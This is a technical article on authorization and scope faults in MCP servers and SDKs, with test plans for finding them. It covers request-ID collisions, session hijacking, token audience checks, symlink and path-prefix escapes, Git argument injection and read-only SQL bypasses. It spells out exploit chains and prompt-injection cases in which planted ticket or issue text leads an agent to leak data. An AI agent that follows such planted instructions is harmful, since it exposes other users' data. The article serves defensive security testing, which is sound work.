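MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which each request has a number and the answer repeats it, so a client can match each answer to its request. The number is unique only within that client. The kits' clients start at 0 and count up, so two people who connect to the same server soon send requests with the same numbers.

This is harmless if the server keeps the clients apart. In the kit for the programming language TypeScript, the developer does so by creating two objects for each client. A server object holds the tools, and a transport object receives requests over the web and returns the answers. The first fault, CVE-2026-25536, appears when clients share these objects. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, explains that the transport keeps a list pairing each request number with the connection that is waiting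 for the answer. Suppose an accountant and a designer from different companies share one transport:

1. The accountant's client sends request 3, a slow search for invoices. The server accepts the accountant's token and notes that answer 3 goes to the accountant's connection.
2. While the search is running, the designer's client sends its own request 3. The server accepts the designer's token and overwrites the note, so answer 3 now goes to the designer's connection.
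3. The search finishes. It ran with the accountant's permissions and found the accountant's invoices.
4. The server looks up number 3 and sends the invoices to the designer's connection.
5. The designer's client is expecting an answer with that number, so it accepts the invoices and hands them to the model. The accountant's client is left waiting.

Both tokens were valid, and the search returned only what the accountant was allowed to see. The server then sent the accountant's result to the designer's client. Stricter sign-in would not have prevented this, and the designer's client could not detect the problem because the number matched its request.

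Sharing only the server object causes a subtler fault, because that object keeps track of only the last transport to connect. If the designer connects while the accountant's search is running, the accountant still gets the final answer. But the designer may receive the search's progress reports and any question the server sends partway through, such as a form for the user to fill in. These messages leak silently only if the request numbers match. Otherwise the kit raises an error. Notices that don't belong to any request go to whoever connected last, regardless of the request numbers.

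The advisory contradicts itself about final answers in this second case. It says that developers who share only the server object are safe if their tools only return results. Elsewhere it explains that an answer goes to the wrong client if the request arrives on an older transport after another client has connected. The explanation is the safer guide because it describes a way for the leak to happen that the reassurance leaves out.

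This fault occurs only when two clients use a server at once, so a developer who tests the server alone will never see it. It is most common in stateless servers, even though they keep no memory between requests and so seem unable to confuse one client with another. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) gives it a severity of 7.1 out of 10.

The fix, released in February 2026, prevents the kit from sharing these objects instead of correcting how shared objects sort answers. Connecting a second transport to a server object now raises an error, and so does sending a second request through a stateless transport. Affected servers now have an outage instead of a leak, which is better because the developer will notice it.

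Packages built on the kit inherited the fault. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), dated 1 April, concerns mcp-handler, which accepted the faulty versions of the kit until its own version 1.1.0. According to the advisory, simultaneous requests could also share "authentication context", the server's record of who has signed in. That would be worse than a misdelivered answer, because a tool that reads the caller's identity from this record could carry out the designer's request with the accountant's permissions.

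### How the official examples brought the fault back

Eight months later, the same mistake turned up in the kit's 2.x packages as CVE-2026-111770. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), an article from a German news site, reports that the project disclosed it on 20 October with four other faults. The 1.x packages had blocked object sharing since February, but the 2.x packages allowed it.

The project's official sample code contained the same flaw. The project publishes add-on packages that connect the kit to Hono, Express, Fastify and Node.js, common tools for building web services. The sample code in the packages' readme files created the server or transport once, at startup, and used it for every client. KIberblick concludes that anyone who followed the examples has probably copied the flaw.

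Such code can easily get through a review because web developers routinely create an object once and reuse it, for instance to avoid opening a new database connection for each visitor. The February advisory had already included sample code with the safe pattern, which creates new objects for every request or session, but a developer starting a new project reads the readme rather than an old advisory about an earlier version.

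Version 2.3.0 adds the missing refusal, so a server that shares objects stops working properly after the update until its developer changes the code. A team that updates in a hurry may see the errors and go back to the version that leaks. Changing the code first to create new objects for each request or session avoids this, because it stops the leak even on the old version.

### Sessions that opened for anyone with the identifier

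Until the protocol's July 2026 revision, a server could give each client a session identifier, which the client sent with its access token in later requests. The token shows who is calling, and the identifier shows which earlier exchange the request continues. The server should check that the identifier was issued to the caller shown by the token.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) describes a flaw in the Python kit, CVE-2026-52869. The kit found a session by its identifier alone and never checked that the caller was the person who had opened it. An attacker with a valid token of their own and someone else's session identifier could send requests in that person's session.

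If the server uses SSE, the older of the kit's two web transports, the response goes to the session's owner, so the attacker can trigger actions but can't read the results. If it uses the newer transport, Streamable HTTP, the attacker receives the response.

The session identifiers are random, so an attacker has to obtain one rather than guess it. OSV mentions logs and observed network traffic as possible sources. Logs are a realistic source for SSE, which puts the identifier in the web address, because many servers log web addresses by default. In CVE-2026-111769, another fault from the October disclosure, the TypeScript client sent the session identifier to a different domain when a server redirected it there, according to KIberblick. Since a TypeScript client can connect to a Python server, an attacker could use this fault to get the identifier needed to exploit the Python kit.

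The corrected Python kit records who opened each session. If anyone else tries to use that session, the kit returns the same "not found" message as for a session that doesn't exist, so an attacker can't use the response to learn whether an identifier is real.

However, the correction may not separate the users of a hosted AI assistant or a gateway. These often register once with the sign-in service and use the same OAuth client ID for all their users. The kit identifies a caller by this client ID, and adds the individual user only if the developer's token-checking code passes on the user's identity. Otherwise, the kit still treats all the users of the assistant or gateway as one person. Developers who have replaced the kit's own sign-in check have to write the comparison themselves.

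In a related fault, the TypeScript kit's experimental feature for long-running tasks did not tie each task to the session that started it (CVE-2026-111767).

The July revision removes sessions, which prevents this kind of mix-up in servers that support only the new version. It doesn't prevent the first kind, which is most common in stateless servers and which the project disclosed again three months after the revision. Each server also has to check for itself who owns a handle, and the revision may bring other ways to confuse one user with another. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarizes a warning from Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, that an attacker can add entries to `_meta`, a new field for extra information. For instance, a server that read the user's role from that field would accept whatever role the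 client had written there.

### Tokens issued for a different service

A company often has one sign-in service that issues tokens for all its internal software. *Securing an MCP Server on ASP.NET Core* (Kovalenko, 2026) gives the example of an MCP server for expenses, with one tool that lists receipts and another that approves payments. The server requires users to be signed in, but it accepts a token issued for the company's file service.

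Every service receives the tokens of the people who use it, so an intruder who takes over a poorly protected service, such as an app for booking meeting rooms, can collect those tokens and present them to the expense server. Each token correctly identifies an employee, even though the intruder is the one presenting it.

Checking the token's audience prevents this, and MCP servers have had to check it since June 2025. But until October 2026 the TypeScript kit had no built-in check, so a server was protected only if its developer had written one. The project disclosed the missing check as CVE-2026-111771.

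The update adds an audience check but leaves it off by default, so a server can run the fixed version and still accept the wrong tokens without any warning. According to KIberblick, developers who want the check have to make two changes together. They must tell the kit which audience to expect and have their token-checking code report the audience it finds. A server with only the first change rejects every request. The project probably left the check off so that the update would not make every existing server do the same. It made the opposite choice for the shared objects disclosed on the same day, where the update breaks an unsafe server at once.

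Some servers also break the rule against forwarding the token to the service behind them. The rule exists partly because this service may rely on the token's audience for its own limits and monitoring, according to Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* (2025).

A token that is valid for a service may not authorize every tool the service offers. In Kovalenko's example, a desktop program that should only read expenses calls the tool that approves them. His server requires a separate permission for each tool, and it checks the approval permission when the request arrives and again just before the payment goes through.

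### How lockdown mode used the first user's credentials

In lockdown mode, the server withholds some authors' text from an agent. It decides whose text to withhold by querying GitHub about the repository and the author's access to it. The result can depend on which user is calling, because two users may not see the same repositories.

According to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server created the object that makes these queries only once, with the credentials of the first person to connect, and then used it for everyone until the process restarted. The fault affected servers that ran as a web service with lockdown mode on. The advisory describes this as the intended setup for many users and gives the server GitHub runs for its Copilot assistant as an example.

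There were three consequences. Part of the check compares login names, and it used the first user's name instead of the current user's. The server also relied on what the first user could see to decide whether a repository was private and who could change its code. A wrong answer could let a stranger's text reach another user's model. Finally, if the first user's token expired or GitHub revoked it, the check failed for everyone. The advisory describes lockdown as broken from then on, but doesn't make clear whether users would receive the unfiltered text or an error.

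A short program demonstrates the fault by showing that two users receive the same object. It doesn't show a planted issue reaching a model, though the code might allow it. An outsider would also need some luck, because they can't normally choose who connects first or what that person can see. The advisory rates the severity as medium.

Code that defends against flow failures can also fail to enforce its own limits. Because of this fault, a maintainer who switched on lockdown mode in response to the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated could still receive a stranger's instructions because a colleague had connected earlier. The maintainer's own settings would not have revealed the problem.

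### Where an update is not enough

NVD's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the versions affected by the lockdown fault. The other version numbers come from OSV and KIberblick.

| Fault | Affected versions | What the software failed to check | Fixed in | What else the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25536 | TypeScript kit 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 | Which client sent the request | 1.26.0 | Stop sharing objects, or the server raises errors |
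| CVE-2026-111770 | TypeScript server package 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | Which client sent the request | 2.3.0 | The same |
| CVE-2026-52869 | Python kit before 1.27.2 | Who opened the session | 1.27.2 | Pass on the user's identity if many users share a client ID |
| CVE-2026-111771 | TypeScript kit 1.6.0 to 1.31.0; server package 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | Which service the token was for | 1.32.0; 2.3.0 | Switch on the check, in two places |
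| CVE-2026-48529 | GitHub's server from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2 | Which user was asking | 1.1.2 | Nothing further |

A scanner that compares version numbers would pass a server in the fourth row once its developer installed the update, even if the check was off. It could also miss a kit that came with another package, unless it examines indirect dependencies.

### How common the problem is in public code

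Huang, Dai and colleagues, in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (March 2026), call the general problem caller identity confusion. A server has it if one caller's authorization lets other callers use the server's tools. The study examined the public source code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.

They built a program that first finds each place where a tool call enters the server's code. It then follows the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service, and looks for a check on the current call along the way. If there is a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server on the researchers' own computer and tests whether the call succeeds.

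The program found missing, cached or reused authorization in 2,846 of the 6,137 servers, or 46.4%. The study's breakdown by popularity classifies only about 5,400 servers, of which about 53% were insecure. The largest group of insecure servers, 1,639, had checks that were partial or relied on what the server held in memory, and 1,279 had no check at all. Only 242 authorized a caller once, stored the result and reused it for later calls, which is the pattern the study's title suggests. Some servers fell into more than one group.

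Whether these servers are dangerous depends on who can reach them. Huang and colleagues describe servers that load a powerful Slack token or Amazon cloud credentials when they start, and use them for every call. The protocol recommends this arrangement for local servers, such as one that runs on its owner's laptop and exchanges messages only with the owner's AI application. But if the server listens on an address that strangers can reach, they can use the owner's account. The program flags the server in both cases because it treats every call as if it might come from a new caller.

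The study assumes that an attacker can send tool calls to a server that a legitimate user has already authorized. It didn't test any live services, so it doesn't show how often that assumption holds. This is a bigger limitation than the program's errors. In a sample of 100 projects, the component that detects authorization found more than 90% of cases and raised false alarms in under 5%.

A smaller check in the same paper comes closer to measuring real danger. In eight of 87 popular open-source projects related to MCP, the researchers found authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Two of the eight already had CVE numbers for similar problems.

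Huang and colleagues recommend tying each token to one caller and one session. Their sample code compares a stored client ID with a name given for the caller at the start of the session. This helps only if the server has verified the name, because a client can supply any name. The current revision of the protocol also has no sessions to tie a token to.

### What the two scans of live servers counted

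*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) examined running servers instead of code, using two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without signing in, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% (2,428 servers) used OAuth.

The researchers then looked for flaws in how the OAuth servers sign people in. They could test only 119, and found at least one flaw in every one and 325 in total. (Their counts for the separate types of flaw add up to 335.)

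The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was in client registration. Many sign-in services for MCP let any program register itself as a client and name the web address that should receive users' authorization codes. These 114 servers accepted any address, so an attacker could register their own and send someone a genuine sign-in link. If that person approved, the attacker would receive the code and could exchange it for a token in the victim's name. On 72 servers, the approval page didn't show where the code would go, so the victim would have been less likely to notice.

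A server can't detect this theft by checking the token more carefully, because the token is valid, names the right service and belongs to a real user. The sign-in process gave it to the wrong person. The study's nine types of flaw all concern the sign-in process. They don't include accepting tokens meant for other services or mixing up users after sign-in.

These findings do not show that every MCP server with OAuth is flawed. To automate their tests, the researchers chose servers that let clients register themselves, which is also where the most common flaw occurs. They had to leave out 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those may well be better protected. The flaws vary in severity, and the researchers stopped short of taking over anyone's account, but they obtained nine CVE numbers for the flaws.

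*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a July 2026 scan that drew on eleven sources, including software directories and web certificate records. Padilla confirmed 640 live servers and ran security tests on 414. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

Padilla later calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", which is wrong because the 380 include servers that require a fixed token or a key. Servers that required no credentials at all were counted in only one run, where they made up 106 of 464, or about 23%.

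The method also skewed the sample towards open servers. To confirm that it had found an MCP server, the scan sent an opening message without credentials and checked for a normal reply. A server that required a token at that point would reject the message, and the scan then left it out of the security tests. A high share of the remaining servers would therefore be likely to lack OAuth.

The two scans produced different results, which shows how much the figures depend on which servers are sampled. About 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample had no OAuth, and 41% required no credential. In Padilla's sample, a larger share had no OAuth, but a smaller share required no credential. The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later.

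| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, March 2026 | Public source code of 6,137 servers | Tools without a check tied to the caller | 46.4% of servers |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 119 live servers with OAuth and open registration | Flaws in signing in | At least one on every server |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live servers that answered a stranger | Absence of OAuth | 91.8% of servers |

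These percentages can't be averaged or read as a trend. One server could count as insecure in the first study and as lacking OAuth in the third, yet have only one user, so it couldn't mix users up. Another could use OAuth correctly and still send the accountant's invoices to the designer, because that mistake happens after the server has checked both tokens. None of the studies estimates how many servers mix users up this way.

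### When a server without OAuth is not at fault

A server that only looks up public information, such as weather forecasts, doesn't need a sign-in page, though it may need to limit how many requests each caller sends. A local server that one person's AI application starts and controls doesn't need OAuth either.

Fixed keys are harder to judge. A server can distinguish its users if each has a different key, but the keys may stay valid for years, and a thief can use a stolen key until someone cancels it. If all users share one key, the server can identify a caller only as a member of the group. That may be enough for a list of office phone numbers, but not for salary records.

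Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers that required no credentials. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Padilla also counted 687 tools on the confirmed servers that advertised being able to run system commands without requiring authentication. The lack of authentication is a fault in these cases because of what the servers expose to strangers. Possible fixes include adding OAuth and taking the server off the public internet.

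### Four tests for caller mix-ups

The tests below are for someone who can run a private copy of the server, not for a buyer testing a service such as Asana's from outside. The tester needs two users, A and B, with different permissions and separate canaries. A script should send the requests, because an ordinary client sets its own request numbers and doesn't show the session identifiers.

The first test recreates the number collision. The tester adds a harmless tool that waits five seconds and returns the caller's canary. A calls it, and two seconds later B calls it with the same request number. If B receives A's canary, the server has leaked it. If A gets no response, the server has probably misdirected the response, even if B's script recorded nothing. The test should run against a single server process, because separate processes don't share objects and would hide the fault. Repeating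 the test with different request numbers shows whether the collision is the cause. Because the script controls the timing and the numbers, a few runs can reveal a fault that might take thousands of attempts to find from outside.

Two variations cover clients that share only the server object. In one, the tool also sends progress reports that contain the canary. In the other, B connects after A connects but before A sends the request. If an error shows that the server is already connected, the kit has blocked the leak, but the developer still has to stop sharing objects.

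For the second test, A opens a session and the script records its identifier. B then sends a harmless request with that identifier and B's own token. The server should respond as it would to a made-up identifier. If the server uses SSE, the tester must also watch A's connection, because any answer would appear there. The test should include two users of the same hosted client, whom the corrected Python kit may still treat as one user. On a server without sessions, the tester can send one of A's handles, such as a basket number, with B's token.

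The third test requires an otherwise valid token that the same sign-in service issued for a different service. An expired or invented token would not work, because the server would reject it for another reason. The server should reject the test token with status code 401. The tester must also confirm that the server accepts a correct token for the same user, since a half-configured TypeScript server rejects everything and would appear to pass.

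The fourth test checks whether the server keeps its first user's credentials. The tester restarts the server, connects as A and then as B, and records what B can see. After another restart, the tester connects as B first and repeats the same requests. The results should be identical. The tester then restarts the server again, connects as A and then as B, revokes A's token and repeats B's requests. On GitHub's server with lockdown mode on, these requests should include reading a public repository issue written by someone who can't change the repository's code. If B's requests fail after A's token is revoked, or if B receives that issue's text, the server is probably still relying on A's credentials.

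## Folder, repository and read-only limits that servers did not enforce

A server can identify its caller correctly and still fail to enforce a limit the user has set. For example, a developer might start an MCP server with the name of one folder and expect it to refuse access to all others. In 2025, security researchers reported that three of the example servers Anthropic published with the protocol did not enforce such limits. One handled files, one ran the version-control program Git, and one queried Postgres databases. The researchers reported no victims.

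### How the filesystem server compared folder names

The filesystem server lets an agent read, write and list files in folders that the user names at startup. It usually runs under the user's own account, so the operating system lets it open any file the user can open. Only the server's code keeps the agent inside the allowed folders.

Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, a report by the security company Cymulate, traced two faults to the function that checks each path. The first, CVE-2025-53110, is a comparison of text. The server accepted any path that began with the same characters as an allowed folder. Suppose a developer allows `/work/atlas` and keeps salary records next to it in `/work/atlas-payroll`:

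| Requested file | Begins with `/work/atlas`? | Inside the allowed folder? |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/atlas/plan.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `/work/atlas-payroll/salaries.csv` | Yes | No |
| `/work/budget/costs.csv` | No | No |

The server refused only the third request. A correct check also requires the path to end right after the allowed folder's name or continue with a slash. The fault exposes only neighbouring folders whose names start with the allowed folder's name, but people often create such folders, for instance by adding "-old" or "-backup" to a project's name.

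The second fault, CVE-2025-53109, involves symbolic links. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that stands for a file or folder somewhere else, and a program that opens the link gets the target. If `/work/atlas/notes` is a link to `/work/budget/costs.csv`, its name passes even a correct comparison. The server had a check for this, but its own error handling cancelled the result:

1. The agent asks for `/work/atlas/notes`, and the name passes.
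2. The server follows the link, finds that the target is outside the allowed folder, and raises an error to refuse the request.
3. Another part of the same function catches the error. Its purpose is to handle new files, which have no location to look up yet, so it checks the folder that contains the requested name.
4. That folder is `/work/atlas`, which is allowed. The server approves the request, and the agent receives the budget file.

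An attacker first needs a link in the right place, and the server operations that Beber lists don't include creating one. A downloaded project can contain links, but in the demonstration a low-privileged user of the same Mac made one at the command line. Claude, running for a more privileged user, then read the protected file it pointed to. Beber also wrote through a link into the folder of programs that macOS starts at login, and Calculator opened at the next login. An attacker could have chosen a more harmful program, which would run with the user's permissions.

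During the tests, the server let Claude open a folder that was not on the list of allowed folders. Claude noticed this afterwards and said it might be a security vulnerability.

Beber reported both faults on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on 1 July. OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), the advisory for the link fault, directs users to version 2025.7.1. NVD's *CVE-2025-67366 Detail* describes a later, related mistake in another developer's server, which checked the path before following links, then opened whatever the link led to. It is safer to follow the links first and check the result, but another program might still replace a file with a link between the check and the opening.

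### How a server for one repository reached others

The Git server's `--repository` startup option names the repository it may work on, and each tool call also includes a repository path. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, which the security company published in January 2026, shows that the code never compared the two. An agent could name any other repository that the server's account could open, and work on it.

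Sources disagree about the cause of this fault, CVE-2025-68145. The code Cyata quotes contains no check, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) also describes the validation as missing. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) instead attributes the fault to an incomplete check that an attacker could bypass with an unusual path.

A second fault let the `git_init` tool turn any folder the server could access into a repository, after which the other Git tools could read its contents into the model's input. Cyata's example is the folder that holds a user's login keys. An outsider could get the keys only if the agent also had a way to send them out. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, the maintainers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25.

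The third fault was that two of the server's tools put the caller's argument straight into a Git command, and Git interprets text that starts with a dash as an option. One option saves the command's output to a file the caller names, so a request to compare two versions could overwrite any file that the server's account could write to. The corrected server rejects arguments that start with a dash and checks that any other argument refers to something in the repository, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025).

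Cyata also got the Git server to run commands by combining it with the filesystem server. A repository's settings can tell Git to run a command whenever someone stages a file (marks it for the next saved version). The Git server created a repository, and the filesystem server wrote the settings, which it could do without leaving its allowed folder. Staging a file through the Git server then ran the attacker's command. Cyata says its findings work on any configuration "out of the box", but this one requires a second tool that can write files.

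Cyata's first report, on 24 June 2025, covered the ignored repository limit and `git_init`. The reviewers marked it "informative" the next day. They reopened it in July, apparently because Cyata had since shown that an attacker could also overwrite files and run commands. The last fixes came on 17 December.

The December fix follows any links in both paths and checks that the requested repository is inside the configured one, but it left a gap in the tool that stages files. OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026) explains that a call could name the permitted repository and a file whose relative path led outside it. The server would stage that file, and later calls might commit and publish it. Invariant's one-repository-per-session rule would not have caught this either, because every call named the permitted repository. Version 2026.1.14 fixes the fault by passing the file's path to Git, which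 refuses files outside the repository.

### When the caller can end the read-only transaction

The Postgres server promised read-only access and relied on a read-only transaction to provide it. A transaction is a group of statements that the database applies or discards together, and the read-only limit lasts only until the transaction ends. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) gives the sequence that defeats this limit:

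1. The server opens a read-only transaction.
2. It sends the caller's text to Postgres without checking how many statements the text contains.
3. The first statement ends the transaction.
4. The second statement changes or deletes data, with all the permissions of the server's database login.
5. The server tries to roll the transaction back. Postgres warns that there is no transaction, and the change remains.

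Postgres applied its rules correctly. It lets any program using a connection end a transaction on it, and the server sent the caller's statements over the same connection.

Postgres checks a role's grants for every statement, so a caller using a role without write permission can't gain it by ending the transaction. Supabase's read-only mode relies on such a role. The server must log in as the limited role, because if it logs in as an administrator and then switches to the limited role, the caller's SQL can switch back. The administrator should also look for database functions that run with their creator's permissions, since a limited role may be able to write by calling one.

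The role doesn't stop a caller from disrupting other users' queries, which requires no permission to write data. Datadog's researchers found that the server reused connections, so one caller could change a connection's settings for the next. When they set a one-millisecond time limit on queries, any longer query on that connection failed, even another user's. Their patch addresses both problems by sending each query in a form that allows only one statement and closing the connection after every call.

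Other database servers tried to recognize harmless queries by their text. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a "read-only" mode that checked only whether the query began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data. A second statement could follow the first unchecked, just as a check for paths beginning with `/work/atlas` also accepts `/work/atlas-payroll`. Akamai found the same test in a server for the database Apache Pinot, where it did not restrict which tables a caller could read.

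Amazon Web Services (AWS) used a list of forbidden inputs to enforce read-only mode in its Postgres MCP server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed that the list was incomplete, so a crafted query could change data in that mode. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that a statement could also get past the read-only check and run operating-system commands on the database's host. This worked only if the server's database role was a superuser or had specific permission to run programs. Otherwise, Postgres would refuse the statement even if it passed the check.

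AWS calls a role with minimal permissions "the strongest control". It also recommends making that role's transactions read-only by default. A caller who can run arbitrary SQL can change this default, but still cannot write if the role lacks write permission.

### Limits in the server and limits in the credential

| Declared limit | What the server's code did | What the process or login could still do | What would have held |
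|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen folders | Compared the start of the path and mishandled links | Open any file the user could | An account or container with access to those folders only |
| One repository | Ignored the limit | Open any repository the user could | The same |
| Read-only database | Opened a transaction the caller could end | Write, if the login had permission | A login without write permission |

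In each case, the limit depended on the server's own code, while its process or database login could have much wider permissions. A faulty or missing check therefore gave the caller those wider permissions. Fixing each mistake helps, but the Git server needed another fix after its repository check was in place, because a different tool took a different kind of path.

A study by He and colleagues examined 24 published MCP vulnerabilities and attributed 18 to weak input validation, including five in which a path led outside its permitted folder. The sample includes only reported vulnerabilities, so it does not measure how common these faults are across all servers. The study's severity ratings also need care because it labels all three of Cyata's Git findings critical, whereas the official advisories rate them medium.

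For files, the credential is the operating-system account that runs the server. A user can create a separate account that has access to one folder, or run the server in a container, an isolated environment in which only that folder is visible. Inside the container, a link to `/work/budget` fails because that folder doesn't exist there. Either setup takes more work than adding a folder's name to a settings file, and the limit applies to the whole server and can't easily change between conversations. The server's own checks remain useful for finer limits and for error messages that users can understand.

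The protocol's documentation has given similar advice. MCP clients can send servers a list of folders called roots. A guide from the Model Context Protocol (2025) explained that roots convey the intended boundaries but that the operating system must enforce them. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) marks the feature as deprecated and describes it as "informational guidance". A user who picks a project folder in an AI application may therefore have sent the server only a suggestion. The filesystem server's startup setting was different, because that server was supposed to refuse access to anything outside the listed folders.

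### The objection that these were only examples

Anthropic and the protocol's other maintainers publish these servers to show developers how MCP works. They warn on the repository's front page that the servers are "not production-ready solutions", and Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* excludes them from vulnerability reporting. On this view, someone who gave an example server access to real data took a risk that the maintainers had warned about.

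Despite this clear warning, an April 2026 copy of the same Model Context Protocol page describes the filesystem server as offering "Secure file operations with configurable access controls". The page also has sample settings for connecting several of these servers to Claude Desktop, including the Postgres server, which the maintainers had archived in May 2025.

People were still downloading that server in August 2025, nearly three months after it was archived. Datadog's researchers counted 21,000 downloads a week, plus 1,000 a week of a version packaged for containers. As with Anthropic's Slack server, the number of downloads is not the number of users. The downloadable version still had the flaw, although a researcher had reported it in November 2024, eight days after the first release. Anthropic had fixed the source code in May 2025 but had not released the fixed package. The software company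 Zed Industries had released its own fixed copy in April.

Developers may also copy such examples into products, as with the TypeScript kit's sample code, and the maintainers can't correct those copies. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) describes the filesystem server's faulty comparison of path beginnings in a product, Claude Code before version 0.2.111, though it may not have been copied from the server. The flaw could expose files outside the agent's working folder. Exploiting it required a neighbouring folder with a matching name and a way to give the agent untrusted text.

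The objection justifies expecting less support and slower fixes. It is weaker as a defence of a setting that fails to enforce its stated limit, because users have no reason to test whether an option called `--repository` does anything.

### Three tests for each declared limit

The tester runs the server with invented data and lists every limit that its settings or documentation promise. A script should send the tool calls, because a model might refuse a request that the server would carry out. For each limit, the tester tries to reach the nearest thing outside it, tries to reach something outside it indirectly, and then tries the same action using the server's credential without going through the server.

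| Limit | Nearest thing outside | Indirect route | Bare credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One folder | A canary file in a neighbouring folder whose name starts with the allowed folder's name | A link in the allowed folder that leads to a canary elsewhere | Open both canaries from the server's operating-system account |
| One repository | A second repository, then an ordinary folder | The permitted repository, with a file path that leads out of it | Run Git on the second repository from the same account |
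| Read-only database | A single statement that adds a row to a test table | The same statement after one that ends the transaction, then a read that calls a function that writes | Log in with the server's database login and add the row |

Before each test, the tester confirms that the server can do the permitted version of the action and that the canary exists. Otherwise a mistyped path could look like a refusal. If the server runs in a container, the bare-credential test has to run inside that container.

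A success in either of the first two columns means the server failed to enforce the limit. If the server refuses both attempts but the action succeeds with the bare credential, the server's code is the only barrier, and the tester should recommend a narrower account or login even though nothing has leaked. If the action also fails with the bare credential, the limit on that action doesn't depend on the server's code.

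Each tool needs its own tests because the Git server's tools did not all check the same things. File tests should cover writing as well as reading, and should include creating a new file inside a linked folder, because servers may handle new files in separate code. To test a Git tool, the tester can change a file in the permitted repository and pass `--stat`, a harmless option that summarizes changes, in place of a version name. If the reply contains the summary, the server lets callers set Git's options.

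## Building a test plan from these cases

To recognize an authorization failure, a tester has to know what each person should be able to do. That information is usually spread across the service's user roles, the server's settings and the token's scopes, so a test plan begins by collecting it in one table.

### The permission table

Each row covers one tool and one person. It lists what that person may do in the underlying service, what the server's credential allows there, and the difference between the two.

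Suppose a company gives its staff an agent for answering customer tickets. The agent's MCP server has three tools, `read_ticket`, `read_invoice` and `post_reply`, and uses one service account for everyone. A support worker handles the tickets assigned to them. A finance manager handles billing tickets and may open any invoice.

| Tool | Person asking | What the person may do | What the credential may do | Difference |
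|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Support worker | Read assigned tickets | Read all tickets | All other tickets |
| `read_ticket` | Finance manager | Read billing tickets | Read all tickets | Tickets not about billing |
| `read_invoice` | Support worker | Nothing | Read all invoices | All invoices |
| `read_invoice` | Finance manager | Read all invoices | Read all invoices | None |
| `post_reply` | Support worker | Reply to assigned tickets | Reply to any ticket | Replies to all other tickets |
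| `post_reply` | Finance manager | Reply to billing tickets | Reply to any ticket | Replies to tickets not about billing |

The tester finds a person's rights by signing in to the service's ordinary website as that person, because a job description may be out of date. The credential's rights come from its scopes or its role in the service.

Only the server's code stops people from reaching what is listed in the "Difference" column. Each of the five rows with a difference gives a direct test. For example, the tester signs in as the support worker and calls `read_invoice`, and the server should refuse the call.

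The row without a difference needs a test too. The finance manager may read every invoice, so the server has nothing to refuse, but a customer could file a billing ticket containing instructions for the agent. If the manager asks the agent to answer that ticket, the agent might copy another customer's invoice into the reply. This would be a flow failure, because the manager was entitled to make all three calls.

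To find such flows, the tester notes who can write the text each tool returns and who can read what each tool sends. In the example, customers write what `read_ticket` returns and read what `post_reply` sends, so any invoice the agent can open might reach the wrong customer. Replacing the shared account with each person's own sign-in would remove most of the differences in the table, but not this flow.

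The table also has to include tools that some users can't see. PortSwigger's guide *MCP server vulnerabilities* warns that a server may hide a tool from a user without stopping that user from calling it. The tester should list the tools from the most privileged account and call each one from every other account. *Otto Support*, from the security company Bishop Fox, recommends registering tools for each session according to the user's role. That limits which tools a misled agent can choose from, but the server must also refuse calls to tools it has not registered for that user.

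Padilla describes two ways besides tools to get data from an MCP server: resources, which are data items that a client requests by address, and prompts, which are text templates. The protocol does not restrict the addresses a server may define, so a resource might return the same invoice that `read_invoice` blocks. Resources therefore need their own rows.

### Accounts, canaries and logs

The tester creates an account for each person in the table and an outsider account with no more access than a new customer. The tester uses a separate administrator account to plant the test records and confirm that they exist. The tester owns all the accounts and invents all the data, so a successful test doesn't expose a real person's data.

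The tester puts a different canary, a unique string, in every record that one account may read and another may not, and keeps a list outside the system of where each canary is and who may see it. If a canary leaks, the tester can use the list to find which boundary it crossed. The canaries should change with every run, because a string from an earlier run could turn up in a chat history or a stored response and look like a new leak.

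For every tool call, the logs should record:

- the time, the run number and the person signed in
- the identity under which the server acted
- the tool, its full arguments and the full response
- whether a person, a setting or nobody approved the call
- the versions of the model, the client and the server

The tester needs this record from more than one place. The client's log shows what the model requested, the server's log shows what arrived, and the service's log shows what it carried out. If a call appears in the server's log but not in the client's, something other than the agent under test may have sent it.

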